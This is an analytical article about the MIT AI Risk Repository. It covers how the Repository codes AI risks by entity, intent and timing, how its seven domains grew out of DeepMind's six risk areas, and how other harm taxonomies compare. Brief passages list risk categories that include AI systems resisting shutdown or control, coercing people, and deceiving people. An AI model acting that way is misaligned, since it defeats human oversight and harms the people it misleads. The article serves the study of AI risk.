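- *Intent* separates outcomes that are expected when someone or something pursues a goal (35%) from unexpected ones (35%). The source doesn't make this clear for the other 30%.
- *Timing* separates risks that occur before an AI system is deployed (13%) from those that occur afterwards (62%). The other 25% fit both or neither.

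Coders choose one option in each part. A warning about the energy demands of generative models goes under "other" for timing, since both training and use consume electricity. The definition of intent is broad enough to cover software, because a harm counts as intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal. The coders marked 51% of the risks in subdomain 7.1 as caused intentionally by an AI system.

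The most common combination, at 18% of all risks, is a human intentionally causing harm with a deployed system. The next, at 14%, is a deployed AI system causing harm unintentionally. Authors agree about the cause of some risks, attributing 87% of risks from false information to AI systems and 81% of risks from fraud to humans. They classify risks from the concentration of power as intentional, unintentional and unclear in almost equal shares.

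These percentages describe how authors word their risks. "A model produces biased text" counts as a risk caused by AI, and "developers choose biased training data" counts as one caused by humans, though both may describe the same event. The percentages therefore can't show whether AI or humans are more to blame. In 2024, the repository attributed 51% of the risks to AI systems and 34% to humans, which ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* summed up as "it's the machine's fault". By the fourth version, after the team had added more documents, the gap had shrunk from 17 percentage points to four.

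### How much of the list each document covers

Slattery and colleagues also recorded which subdomains each document mentions. In the March 2026 version, the median document mentions 8 of the 24, and the range is 1 to 20. The document that mentions 20 is a 2024 study of risk sources and risk management by Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues, written to support technical standards. It omits AI welfare, polluted information, unequal performance across groups and the devaluation of human effort. DeepMind's 2021 report had already listed the last two.

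When the first version came out, MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory that helped produce it, presented similar results as evidence of "critical gaps". The average document in that version mentioned 34% of the 23 subdomains, and the most thorough mentioned about 70%. Slattery said he worried that decision-makers who relied on an incomplete overview could develop "collective blind spots".

The worry is reasonable for a regulator who relies on one document, but the scores are a poor measure of a document's quality. The team built the list from the combined contents of all the documents, so nearly any one of them would cover only part of it. Many authors also narrowed their subject on purpose. The report on multi-agent risks scores 1 out of 24 because it deals with one subject at length.

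The scores also don't measure depth, so one sentence about job losses earns the same mark as a chapter. Counting entries can also give a different impression from counting documents. Multi-agent risks make up 3% of all entries but appear in 7% of documents, while competition between developers makes up 1% of entries but appears in 21% of documents. Many authors mention competition briefly, whereas a few describe multi-agent risks in great detail.

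The lowest figures need particular care. The 3% for AI welfare represents two documents, a 2016 literature review and a 2025 taxonomy led by Risto Uuk. Slattery also co-wrote the taxonomy, and both men are authors of the Repository. The taxonomy mentions 18 subdomains, the joint second-highest count, but its authors probably knew the Repository's categories well when they wrote it.

The 7% for multi-agent risks represents five documents, all among the 18 added in 2025, when the team created the subdomain. The share among those 18 is 28%. The 56 earlier documents may not cover these risks, or the team may not have rechecked them after creating the subdomain.

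The documents also aren't independent of one another. Six come from DeepMind or Google DeepMind, more than from any other institution. Weidinger led three of these, which are counted separately and make up a quarter of the twelve documents that mention unequal performance across groups. The 2021 report is the most cited document in the collection, with 1,106 citations by November 2025, so other authors probably took some of their categories from it. A risk that appears in many of these documents has become a standard item in such lists, but it isn't necessarily more likely or more serious than the others.

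### The scores of the DeepMind documents

Readers can use the same coding to compare DeepMind's documents with one another. The table adds the 2024 report on AI assistants by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, which had the highest score in the first version.

| Document | Subdomains mentioned | Gained since the previous document | Lost since the previous document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 report | 13 | | |
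| 2022 paper | 13 | None | None |
| 2023 framework | 15 | Polluted information and loss of shared reality; AI pursuing its own goals | None |
| Gabriel and colleagues, 2024 | 16 | Security vulnerabilities; loss of human agency; governance failure; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness | Unfair discrimination; unequal performance; devaluation of human effort; environmental harm |

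All four are well above the median. The 2021 report and the 2022 paper mention none of the six subdomains in the seventh domain. They also omit attacks on AI systems, the loss of human agency, polluted information, competition between developers and failures of governance.

The first subdomain gained in 2023 corresponds to the framework's entry on pollution of the information ecosystem. The second, on AI pursuing its own goals, is harder to trace because none of the framework's 21 entries is about that. In describing this subdomain, Slattery and colleagues cite the framework on systems that resist control or shutdown and on systems that coerce people into harmful acts. It is the only subdomain in the seventh domain that the framework is marked as covering, but it is enough for the framework to count as covering all seven domains.

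The coding is too coarse to show some of the changes described earlier. The 2022 paper no longer named help with building weapons as a risk, but its score didn't change because cyberattacks and weapons share a subdomain. The 2023 framework dropped surveillance and censorship but kept its mark for subdomain 4.1 because that subdomain also includes disinformation.

Similar scores can also hide large differences in content. Gabriel's report scores only one point more than the 2023 framework, but it is marked for five subdomains that the framework lacks and is missing four that the framework has. It is not marked for multi-agent risks, although it discusses how assistants acting for different people should cooperate. Its score has been 16 since the Repository's first version, and its percentage has fallen from 70% to 67% only because the list grew from 23 subdomains to 24.

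### Limits of the Repository

Slattery and colleagues had one person code each risk and discussed difficult cases as a team, though they say that having two people extract and code every risk would reduce bias and error. Since the second version, one author has done both the extraction and the coding for each update, so a misread description may go unnoticed.

The repository's team also hasn't tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way. It could give several outsiders the same sample of risks and measure how often they agree. This matters because many risks fit more than one subdomain and the coder has to choose one. Until somebody runs such a study, small differences in the table, such as 4% against 5%, mean very little. The finding that AI welfare is rare in these documents is much more reliable, since a few different coding decisions wouldn't change it.

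The categories themselves also have limits. The AI Risk Repository acknowledges that assigning a risk either to a human or to an AI system simplifies cases where both cause the harm together, the kind of harm the 2023 framework emphasised. It also notes that "before deployment" and "after deployment" aren't always separate stages, because developers now release a model, monitor it, retrain it and release it again.

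Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the Repository leaves out how likely and severe risks are and how they affect one another. They say that the right balance between risks before and after deployment depends on evidence outside their review. But they also write that their mapping reveals "safe harbors" for innovation, where risks are "well-understood and manageable". This claim goes further than their data, because the entries show that people have described a risk, not that anyone can manage it.

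The paper declares two interests. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the work but had no role in the research, according to the authors. Two authors work for Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI risks and could benefit from greater concern about them. The authors say this didn't influence the classification. Readers can check part of that claim because the team has published the full database, with a quotation and page number for its entries.

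## How six risk areas became seven domains: the coding record

Slattery and colleagues built their domains by *best-fit framework synthesis*, a review method that starts from an existing classification and changes it wherever the collected items do not fit. They cite as a worked example a 2011 health review by Carroll, Booth and Cooper, about people's views on taking substances that might prevent cancer. The team applied the method in five steps:

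1. They chose the most suitable classification from those they had collected.
2. They turned its descriptions into rules for coding.
3. They coded a sample of risks under those rules.
4. They looked for common themes among the risks that had no place, then added, renamed or redefined categories.
5. They repeated the coding and revision until the categories could hold the risks in the database.

For example, the coder compared a risk's description with the 2022 paper's text on misinformation to decide whether the risk belonged under false or misleading information.

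Supplementary notes to the 2026 paper describe each round of coding and list the resulting categories. The notes have gaps, and some changes are visible only by comparing one list with the next. DeepMind published nothing similar about its own revisions.

### Why the team started from the 2022 paper

Slattery and colleagues say they chose DeepMind's categories because the DeepMind papers were among the most cited in the collection, the categories were among the most comprehensive, and DeepMind had revised them over several publications.

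The citation counts support the first reason for two of the three papers. An earlier edition of the Repository paper lists 644 citations for the 2021 report and 340 for the 2022 paper, the two highest totals among the documents then included. The 2023 framework ranked sixteenth in November 2025, with 139. Citations measure how well known a classification is, but they don't measure how well it fits risks identified by other people.

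The 2022 paper covers 13 subdomains, which makes it joint fifth for breadth among the first 43 documents, behind Gabriel's report on AI assistants and the 2023 framework. This comparison probably favours the 2022 paper a little, because the team developed the subdomains from that paper's categories.

DeepMind's repeated revisions are weaker evidence of the categories' quality than they seem, because many of the same people wrote all three papers and outsiders had not tested the categories. The 2022 revision also moved no risk from one area to another.

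### The first 100 risks

Alexander Saeri, one of the Repository's authors, coded 100 risks and discussed the results with Peter Slattery. The notes do not include his method for choosing the 100.

The risks that most often fit none of the six areas were failures and limitations of AI systems, or weaknesses that attackers could exploit. DeepMind's "Malicious Uses" does not obviously cover attacks on the model itself, such as corrupting its training data. The notes describe one new category for technical problems, but the resulting list splits them between two areas. Security joined privacy in an area renamed "Information & Security", and the rest went into a seventh area, "AI system capability & safety".

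Other risks suited one of the six areas but none of the risks listed within it. Saeri grouped these by theme and added subcategories. The notes name two, "race dynamics and competitive pressure" and "governance failure", both of which went into the environmental and socioeconomic area. Comparing the lists reveals two more:

- "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality", under misinformation, has almost the same name as an entry in the 2023 framework. The team added definitions from that framework to the coding rules in this round, so the name probably came from there. The final description is mainly about "filter bubbles", in which people see only what matches their beliefs, and it cites other documents.
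- "Delegating essential decisions to AI", under human-computer interaction, covers people who lose skills, autonomy or a sense of meaning because machines decide for them.

After this round the list had 24 subcategories. Fourteen can be traced to the 20 risks in the 2022 paper, and the other ten were new. The drop from 20 to 14 came from mergers and from risks that lost their own headings. For instance, leaking sensitive information and correctly inferring it became one subcategory. The method does not require such mergers, because a risk that already has a category fits by definition. The notes give no reason for them, but a shorter list may have been easier to use.

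### The second 100 risks

Saeri then coded another 100 risks, checked his earlier decisions and discussed the results with three colleagues. The notes list two changes.

One change was to widen the labels beyond language models. Only ten of the first 43 documents were specifically about large language models, and others discussed machine learning, algorithms in general or artificial general intelligence. The team therefore changed "Lower performance for some languages and social groups" to "Unequal performance across groups", which applies to face-recognition systems too. They also rewrote some coding criteria to cover an AI system's decisions and actions as well as the text it produces.

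The other was a new subcategory for the welfare and rights of AI systems. Slattery and colleagues placed it in the seventh area, arguing that "safety" could include the safety of AI systems from people. However, "AI sentience and rights" is already on the list printed after the first round. The team may have saved that list too late, or the notes may describe a change of name as an addition. The notes are therefore less reliable about exactly when changes were made than about what changed.

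They also omit several changes that the lists make plain:

- "Misrepresentation and exclusion" lost its separate place.
- The word "surveillance" appeared in a title for the first time.
- The concentration of power joined the unfair distribution of benefits.
- "Lethal autonomous weapons" left the seventh area.

In the final descriptions, the team explains why it put autonomous weapons under malicious use, with cyberattacks and other weapons. Autonomous weapons can malfunction like any other AI system, but the team regards most of their risks as the result of deliberate human decisions.

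### The remaining 577 risks

By this stage there were 22 subcategories. Saeri used them to code everything left in the database, then presented the list to all the co-authors. Their feedback led to a short definition for each subcategory and to one structural change, splitting "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values".

That subcategory had combined what a system does, such as resisting shutdown, with what it can do, such as helping to design a weapon. The team kept the original title for the first kind of risk and created "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" for the second, bringing the total to 23.

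The distinction is useful because training a model to follow instructions might prevent the first problem but do nothing about a criminal who exploits the second. The distinction is less clear in the collected risks than in the definitions. In the 2026 figures, the coders attributed 90% of the risks from dangerous capabilities to AI systems and 7% to humans. They also classed 67% as intentional acts by AI, compared with 51% of the risks from conflicting goals. Wording may again explain part of this, since "The model can deceive people" has an AI system as its subject regardless of who might want the deception.

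This division also differs from the changes in the first round because the risks already had a category, which the co-authors decided contained too much. In the first version of the Repository, the two subdomains together held about 12% of the risks. They would have been the largest subdomain if they had not been divided.

### The later addition of multi-agent risks

The notes end with the third round, when the team considered the list complete for the risks then in the database. They do not cover the twenty-fourth subdomain, on multi-agent risks. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, that subdomain was added in the update that brought the repository to 65 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative had announced in December 2024 that new documents might lead it to change its definitions.

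A 2025 report on multi-agent risks by Lewis Hammond and colleagues most likely prompted the new subdomain. The Repository team relied heavily on the report to describe the subdomain and assigned it to no other. But they have not published a list of the risks that did not fit, although they outlined those risks for the first round. Readers of the preprint can also miss the addition, because the abstract that Slattery and colleagues revised on 10 April 2025 still describes 777 risks from 43 taxonomies.

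### Where the 20 risks went

The table traces each risk in the 2022 paper to its final subdomain, using the paper's numbering. Only one link appears in the notes, the change from "Hate speech and offensive language" to "Offensive content", and the others are inferences. "Title" means that much of the wording carried over, "definition" means that the subdomain's definition covers the risk, and "citation" means that the subdomain's longer description cites the 2022 paper on the point.

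| Area | Risk in the 2022 paper | After the first round | Final subdomain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Social stereotypes, unfair discrimination | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Title |
| I | Hate speech and offensive language | Offensive content | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | First change stated; then definition |
| I | Exclusionary norms | Misrepresentation and exclusion | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Title, but weak |
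| I | Lower performance for some languages and social groups | Same | 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | Title, citation |
| II | Leaking sensitive information | Leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information | 2.1 Compromise of privacy | Title |
| II | Correctly inferring sensitive information | Leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information | 2.1 Compromise of privacy | Title |
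| III | False or misleading information | Generating or spreading false information | 3.1 False or misleading information | Title, citation |
| III | Material harm from false or poor information | Generating or spreading false information | 3.1 False or misleading information | Definition, citation |
| IV | Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Disinformation and manipulation at scale | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Title, citation |
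| IV | Code for cyber security threats | Cyberattacks, weapon development or mass harm | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Definition, citation |
| IV | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Fraud, scam and targeted manipulation | 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Title, citation |
| IV | Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Not named | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Title, citation |
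| V | Stereotypes through implied gender or ethnic identity | Not named | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Definition only |
| V | Overreliance on human-like systems, or unsafe use | Overreliance, unsafe use and loss of social connection | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Title, citation |
| V | Exploiting trust to reach private information | Not named | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Definition, citation |
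| V | Nudging, deception or manipulation | Not named | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Definition, citation |
| VI | Environmental harms from operating models | Environmental damage | 6.6 Environmental harm | Title, citation |
| VI | Inequality and job quality | Inequality and job quality | 6.2 Inequality and worse jobs | Title, citation |
| VI | Undermining creative economies | Economic and cultural value of human effort | 6.3 Devaluation of human effort | Definition, citation |
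| VI | Unequal access to benefits | Unfair distribution of benefits | 6.1 Centralised power and unfair distribution of benefits | Title, citation |

The 20 risks fall into 13 subdomains, the same 13 that the team marked when they coded the 2022 paper. This agreement makes the table as a whole more credible but doesn't confirm each row. In their own paper, the team published marks for whole documents rather than individual risks, so a risk could belong to a different one of the 13 without changing the total.

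Only one risk appears to have moved to another area. The 2022 paper classified a voice assistant presented as a submissive woman under human-computer interaction. In the Repository, this risk best fits the definition of unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, and neither subdomain on human-computer interaction mentions stereotypes.

Several other risks could fit more than one subdomain. The Repository's description of privacy includes AI systems that exploit users' trust to obtain personal information, and manipulation also appears under fraud and under dangerous capabilities. For these risks, the table lists the subdomain whose description is closest to the original risk.

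### Exclusionary norms

The 2022 paper's entry on exclusionary norms includes the example of a model that defines a family as a married couple with children. Weidinger and colleagues also warn of a "frozen moment", in which a model trained on text from one period keeps expressing that period's norms after society has changed. For instance, it may treat "queer" only as an insult although many people have reclaimed the word.

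Both examples fit naturally under "Misrepresentation and exclusion" after the first round of coding. The second round dropped "exclusion" from the titles of both the subcategory and the whole area. It also combined "misrepresentation" with unfair discrimination, which was now defined as unequal treatment that results in unfair outcomes and unfair representation of groups.

The family example still fits, mainly because of the reference to representation. The model's definition of a family leaves out a single parent's family, even though the parent who reads it has not lost a loan or a job. The longer description of the subdomain does mention exclusion as one effect of stereotypes. Exclusion also appears under unequal performance, where it means that bad design leaves some people unable to use a system.

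The example of the frozen moment has no clear place in the taxonomy. Its nearest match is subdomain 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness), whose description mentions systems with obsolete moral reasoning. But the team did not mark the 2022 paper for 7.3, so they evidently did not code the example there. They may have coded the whole entry as discrimination, since they assigned each risk to a single category.

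Weidinger and colleagues suggest addressing outdated norms with models that keep learning, or that look up information in a separate body of text that is easier to update. For a model that promotes one standard of beauty, they suggest further training on chosen answers that stress that beauty is subjective. A developer who looked only at the definition of unfair discrimination would find little reason to think about keeping a model up to date.

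### Illegitimate surveillance and censorship

After the first round, the malicious-use area had three subcategories: disinformation and manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons, and fraud. None of their titles mentioned surveillance or censorship. After the second round, the title of subcategory 4.1 became "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale".

There is no explanation for this in the notes, but the reason is probably the decision to look beyond text generation. Disinformation requires a model to write, but a government that wants to find its critics needs one to read and sort what other people have written. A list concerned mainly with a model's output could easily leave out this second use.

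Subdomain 4.1 now covers disinformation campaigns, malicious surveillance, and automated censorship and propaganda. Its longer description cites the 2021 report and the 2022 paper when discussing surveillance, so that part can be traced to DeepMind. For censorship, it cites a 2022 framework for AI governance by Bernd Wirtz and colleagues.

The Repository's short definition also replaces DeepMind's "illegitimate" surveillance with "malicious" surveillance, and refers to the aim of manipulating politics, opinion or behaviour. Surveillance is illegitimate if the people watching have no right to do it. An official who sincerely believes that reading everyone's messages will prevent crime may not be malicious, but the surveillance could still be illegitimate. The longer description uses the word "illegitimate", so a careful coder would probably include this case, but someone working from the short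 definition might not.

Surveillance risks could also be coded under centralised power, since that subdomain's description includes governments' use of AI for excessive censorship, oppression and surveillance. A coder could reasonably choose it for a risk about the growth of state power, and 4.1 for a risk about a particular surveillance campaign. Anyone searching the Repository for surveillance should therefore check both subdomains and the one on privacy.

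### The causal classification and its different ancestor

The Repository's classification of causes doesn't come from DeepMind. The team began with Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, which they chose because it was highly cited, simple and comprehensive, with adequate definitions. Yampolskiy combined the time at which an AI system becomes dangerous with the reason, which gave him eight pathways:

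| | External cause: on purpose | External cause: by mistake | External cause: environment | Internal cause: independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A | C | E | G |
| After deployment | B | D | F | H |

Someone who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain follows pathway B. A system that repeatedly improves itself while in use until it becomes dangerous follows pathway H.

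To code risks with this scheme, the team first separated cause from intent. They coded each risk by whether its cause was internal or external to the AI system, whether it was intentional, and its timing. Pathway B became external, intentional and after deployment, and pathway H internal, unintentional and after deployment. The team also allowed for risks that were unclear or fitted both options.

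Three authors then coded a sample. They found "cause" too broad, since intent and timing also seemed to be part of a cause, so they replaced it with "actor", which later became "entity". The options became AI, human, and a third for everything else, including the aliens mentioned in one document. They also found that "environmental" described the absence of an actor more than a kind of intent, so they moved it. They changed "unclear" to "ambiguous" because "unclear" was too easy to confuse with "unintentional".

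After three rounds, the team had its final scheme of entity, intent and timing. Timing had changed least, but Yampolskiy had not defined deployment, so the team took it to mean the point at which end users, not only developers, are using a product.

The change from cause to entity allowed the final scheme to code an AI system as causing harm intentionally. The original eight pathways in Yampolskiy's table did not provide for this, because only an external cause could be "on purpose" and the team had coded his independent pathways as unintentional. In the 2026 figures, roughly 8% of the risks are coded as intentionally caused by an AI system.

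### Did the six areas last because the method began with them?

All six of DeepMind's areas have a recognisable successor among the Repository's seven domains, which cover 777 risks from 43 documents. The Repository's method makes this much weaker evidence that the areas describe real divisions among AI risks than it would otherwise be.

In best-fit synthesis, a category stays unless there is a reason to change it, and DeepMind's areas were broad enough that many such reasons never arose. "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms" could include weak regulation and competition between companies without becoming obviously wrong. The team also added definitions from the 2021 and 2023 papers to the coding rules, which made it easier for a risk to match a category. The risks they coded included those from DeepMind's own papers, which fitted DeepMind's categories, and others from documents those papers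 had probably influenced.

Slattery and colleagues describe the published classifications as made through different "lenses", each of which reveals some aspects of AI risk and obscures others. They acknowledge that their own findings involve a particular lens too. The classification they started from must have been part of that lens.

The sizes of the domains also suggest that the starting point mattered. Misinformation contains 5% of the classified risks and human-computer interaction 7%, while the seventh domain contains 26%. A team that grouped the risks without a starting framework might well have divided the largest group and combined some of the smaller ones. Size is not the only reason to give a subject its own domain, but the 2022 paper had already listed two of the smallest as separate areas.

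The seventh area appeared after only 100 risks, and the other 677 produced no eighth. This looks like a sign that the structure was sound, but a large gap would have appeared early in any case. If a kind of risk makes up a share *p* of a large database, the probability that a random sample of 100 contains none of it is about

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

The chance that the sample misses a kind of risk entirely is 37% if that kind makes up 1% of the risks, and practically zero if it makes up 24%, the seventh domain's share in the Repository's first version. Sampling can't explain why there is no eighth area, because the later rounds covered every remaining risk. But by then the seven areas may have been broad enough to fit almost any risk.

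Because the coding method favoured DeepMind's list, the risks that did not fit it are better evidence than the categories that survived. The coder tried to place system failures, attacks and governance failures in the list and could not. By the March 2026 figures, about 42% of the classified risks are in subdomains with no clear precursor in the 2022 paper. The seventh domain accounts for 26 percentage points of this, and subdomains added to the other six account for 16. The six areas therefore lasted mainly as headings, and much of what is now under them is new.

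This evidence is also limited because one person did the coding in all three rounds. A coder who applied the categories more loosely might have put an attack on a model under malicious use. Even so, a different coder would probably not have fit everything in the seventh domain into the original six risk areas.

The same method changed Yampolskiy's taxonomy more than it changed DeepMind's. The team kept his division by time but replaced his distinction between internal and external causes. The team could therefore replace a central part of a starting classification when coders found it unworkable, which suggests that DeepMind's areas were at least usable. The comparison is imperfect because three people tested the causal scheme in its first round and one tested the domains.

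A stronger test would be to code the same risks from a different starting point, such as the 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which is already in the collection. The Repository codes it as covering disinformation and influence, weapons, concentrated power, competition, governance failure and AI systems with their own goals, but not discrimination, privacy or false information. Coders would have to create places for those three subjects. If they ended up with separate domains for discrimination, privacy and misinformation, DeepMind's boundaries would have much better support. If they grouped false information with other unreliable output, the separate misinformation domain would look more like a carryover from DeepMind's report.

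Results for the least natural groupings, such as carbon emissions with job quality, would be the most informative. People who had never seen DeepMind's heading would be unlikely to put those two together.

Researchers could measure the overall agreement by taking every pair of risks and checking whether both classifications put the two together or both keep them apart. This gives the Rand index:

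R = (a + b) / [n(n − 1) / 2]

Here *a* is the number of pairs together in both classifications, *b* the number apart in both, and *n* the number of risks. The first version's 777 risks form 301,476 pairs. With seven domains, most pairs would be apart anyway, so researchers would need the chance-corrected index. They would also need several coders for each starting point, to separate the framework's effect from one coder's habits.

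A simpler check would be to examine the risks that still have no category. Slattery and colleagues assigned 91% of the first 777 risks to the domain taxonomy, and 87% after the total grew to 1,725. If they left the earlier decisions alone, they assigned only about 84% of the additions. Some of the unassigned risks may have been too vague to classify, which would be little evidence of a problem with the categories. But if many were clearly described and still fitted no domain, the list of domains would need revising again.

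## Classifications built by other methods

Several research teams have classified the harms of AI without starting from DeepMind's six areas. Their work offers a rough check on whether those areas reflect more than DeepMind's own choices. Five of these classifications appeared between 2022 and 2024, three based on reviews of research, one on laws and company rules, and one on news reports. They share many individual risks with the DeepMind documents but group them quite differently. None is wholly independent, because every team either cited DeepMind's taxonomies or included people who had helped write them.

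### Reviews of research

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, asked how computing researchers describe the harms of algorithms of all kinds, from search engines to face recognition. This was a *scoping review*, which maps what a field has written about a subject. They searched a database of computing research, followed citations, and added reports from advocacy groups and professional bodies. After excluding 38 items they had 172. Two researchers recorded every kind of harm they found, and the team grouped the results into five types:

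- *Representational harms* reinforce demeaning or stereotyped beliefs about a social group.
- *Allocative harms* deny people jobs, housing, benefits or income unfairly.
- *Quality-of-service harms* arise when a system works worse for some groups. In one study, speech recognition made nearly twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers.
- *Interpersonal harms* include stalking, loss of privacy and loss of control over one's own life.
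- *Social system harms* affect whole societies, through misinformation, damage to the environment or exploited labour, for example.

Shelby and colleagues quote a taxonomy of language-model risks, with page numbers that match DeepMind's 2022 paper. One quotation is the "women doctors" example, which DeepMind took from Bender and colleagues, so anyone counting documents that mention this harm would count one observation three times. DeepMind used the phrase to illustrate exclusionary norms, while Shelby and colleagues use it to illustrate stereotyping.

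They avoided DeepMind's categories but drew on others from earlier research on fairness in machine learning. Their search terms included "allocative harm" and "representational harm", so the search was bound to find both. They took the six subtypes of representational harm from a taxonomy of image-tagging systems by Katzman and colleagues. They kept one of these, the alienation of social groups, even though they reported that nothing else in their collection set it out.

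Hagendorff (2024), in *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, came closer to starting without preset categories. He searched for work on generative AI from 2021 onwards, screened 1,120 documents and selected 162, then found another 17 through citations and later monitoring. He coded the documents paragraph by paragraph and created a new label whenever he met a new ethical point. This produced 378 issues in 19 topics. He ranked the topics by how often they appeared, and fairness came first, followed by safety, harmful content and false output.

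He cites DeepMind's 2022 paper under nine of the 19 topics, including fairness, privacy, false output and job losses, but not under safety, security, alignment, governance or transparency. Those subjects are close to the ones the Repository's team had to add to DeepMind's six areas, so he and the team found much the same gaps using different methods.

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) used the 2022 paper more directly, as one of eight starting points for a citation search. That search found 64 papers, and a search of five databases found 114. Eleven papers were in both sets, which left 167. The team coded each paper from its abstract, sorted the results into 14 categories, then marked whether each harm fell on individuals, society or the *biosphere*, meaning ecosystems and the planet as a whole.

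The three levels draw attention to who or what suffers. Mining metals for computer chips, for example, can injure a miner, break up a local community and pollute a river. A single entry for environmental damage could easily miss the harm to the miner and the community. But the levels separate risks poorly. Of the 72 papers the team listed under bias, 71 count at the individual level and 71 at the social level, so at least 70 count at both.

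The two reviews of generative AI differ sharply on how common safety topics are. Safety, including catastrophic risk, is Hagendorff's second most common topic. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues found only two papers on catastrophic or extreme risks (1.2% of their collection) and two (also 1.2%) on *value misalignment*, their term for output that conflicts with the user's norms and values. The difference may come largely from the coding. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues based their count on abstracts, so it would miss a risk that many papers discuss briefly in the body, while Hagendorff's results would include it. They also set out to correct what they saw as too much attention to catastrophic risk, and they chose starting papers about algorithmic harm.

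### Laws, company rules and news reports

In the 2024 paper *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, Zeng and colleagues took their categories from policies instead of research. They analysed eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. The company policies were mostly rules about what customers may do with a model. The team read every line, extracted each risk that a policy named, and grouped the risks from the bottom up. They avoided using language models for this work because a model might invent something.

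Zeng and colleagues ended with 314 detailed categories, which they grouped into 45, then 16, then four: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. The total is large partly because they created 132 of the categories (42%) by combining lists. They produced 72 by combining kinds of privacy violation with types of personal data, and 60 by combining discriminatory acts with 20 characteristics such as age and religion.

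Zeng and colleagues cite DeepMind's 2021 report and 2023 framework as examples of taxonomies they wanted to improve on. They thought existing taxonomies relied too much on academic literature and did not fully reflect government and company documents. They found that every company prohibited privacy violations, harassment and criminal activity in some form. None prohibited using AI to disempower workers, although a White House order then in force had mentioned the issue. They also report that all three jurisdictions share seven categories, but they list ten, including privacy violations, discrimination and automated decisions.

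A list built from rules also includes what their writers want to forbid, whether or not it harms anyone. One of the 314 categories is subverting state authority, which appears mainly in Chinese regulations and the policies of Chinese companies. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing some of these prohibitions amounts to censorship. DeepMind's 2021 and 2022 lists treat censorship as a harm, so a company following them might protect an act that it would prevent if it followed the list of 314 categories.

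Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) based the classification in *Generative AI Misuse* mainly on news reports. They took their first categories from published research on malicious use, then revised them while reading 191 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Two authors reviewed each report and discussed any disagreements. The classification excludes accidents and false output that nobody caused deliberately, so it roughly matches one of DeepMind's six areas, malicious use.

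Within that area, they distinguish exploiting what a model can do from attacking the model itself. Their table lists ten exploitation tactics, such as impersonating a real person, and nine kinds of attack, although they count eight in the text. Nearly nine in ten cases involved exploitation. Most of the attacks were demonstrations by researchers, and they found only two in real use.

The most common goals were influencing opinion (27%), making money (21%), and scams or fraud (18%). Marchal and colleagues call these shares of cases, but they calculated them from 249 pairings of a tactic with a goal, so a case with several tactics counts more than once. They also warn that journalists prefer sensational stories and that covert attacks may never reach the news. They define surveillance in their list of goals, but their table of counts has no column for it. The missing column is only weak evidence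 that nobody used AI for surveillance, because a government has good reason to keep such use secret.

A category of malicious use defined by the user's bad intentions would probably miss some cases. Campaign staff for an Argentine presidential candidate used AI images to make him look strong, and activists recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to lobby the US Congress for gun control. Marchal and colleagues consider such uses potentially harmful even where nobody intended harm or broke a company's rules.

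The paper cites none of the three DeepMind taxonomies, but it isn't independent of them, because three of its six authors (Nahema Marchal, Iason Gabriel and William Isaac) helped write the 2023 framework.

### The categories side by side

The table shows the closest matches to the six areas of the 2022 paper. Many are partial, and another reader might place some of them differently.

| DeepMind area | Shelby and colleagues | Hagendorff | Zeng and colleagues | Domínguez Hernández and colleagues | Marchal and colleagues |
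|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms | Fairness; harmful content | Discrimination; hate and toxicity | Bias; toxic output, under unreliable performance | Hate, as a goal |
| Information hazards | Privacy, under interpersonal harms | Privacy | Privacy | Privacy; data leaks, under cybersecurity | Attacks that expose training data |
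| Misinformation | Information harms, under social system harms | Hallucinations | Advice in regulated fields (partial) | Misinformation and propaganda; inaccurate output | Outside its scope |
| Malicious uses | Technology-facilitated violence; disinformation | Cybercrime; disinformation, under harmful content | Security; deception; political use; crime | Cybersecurity; misuse | Nearly the whole scheme |
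| Human-computer interaction | Loss of agency; damage to well-being | Interaction risks | Manipulation (partial) | Overdependency in human-computer interaction | Outside its scope |
| Environmental and socioeconomic | Economic loss; socio-economic and environmental harms | Labour; sustainability; creativity | Economic harm, without the environment | Systemic social and economic risks; environmental effects | Use of others' intellectual property |
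| Little or no match | Cultural harms | Safety; security; alignment; governance; transparency; education | Child harm; self-harm; automated decisions | Lock-in and opacity; value misalignment; catastrophic risks | Most attacks on AI systems |

Discrimination and privacy appear in all four broad schemes. False information appears in all three reviews but has no clear equivalent in the company's rules for customers, probably because those rules cover what customers do rather than a model's accidental mistakes. The nearest match is a ban on using a model for unsupervised medical, legal or financial advice.

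The taxonomies differ much more in how they group risks than in which risks they include. DeepMind treated surveillance as malicious use in its first two lists. Hagendorff puts it under privacy, and Domínguez Hernández and colleagues put it under misuse. DeepMind separated deliberate disinformation from accidental error, whereas Shelby and colleagues put both under information harms. DeepMind classed unequal access to AI as a socioeconomic problem, while Hagendorff puts it under fairness.

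### Categories found in only some schemes

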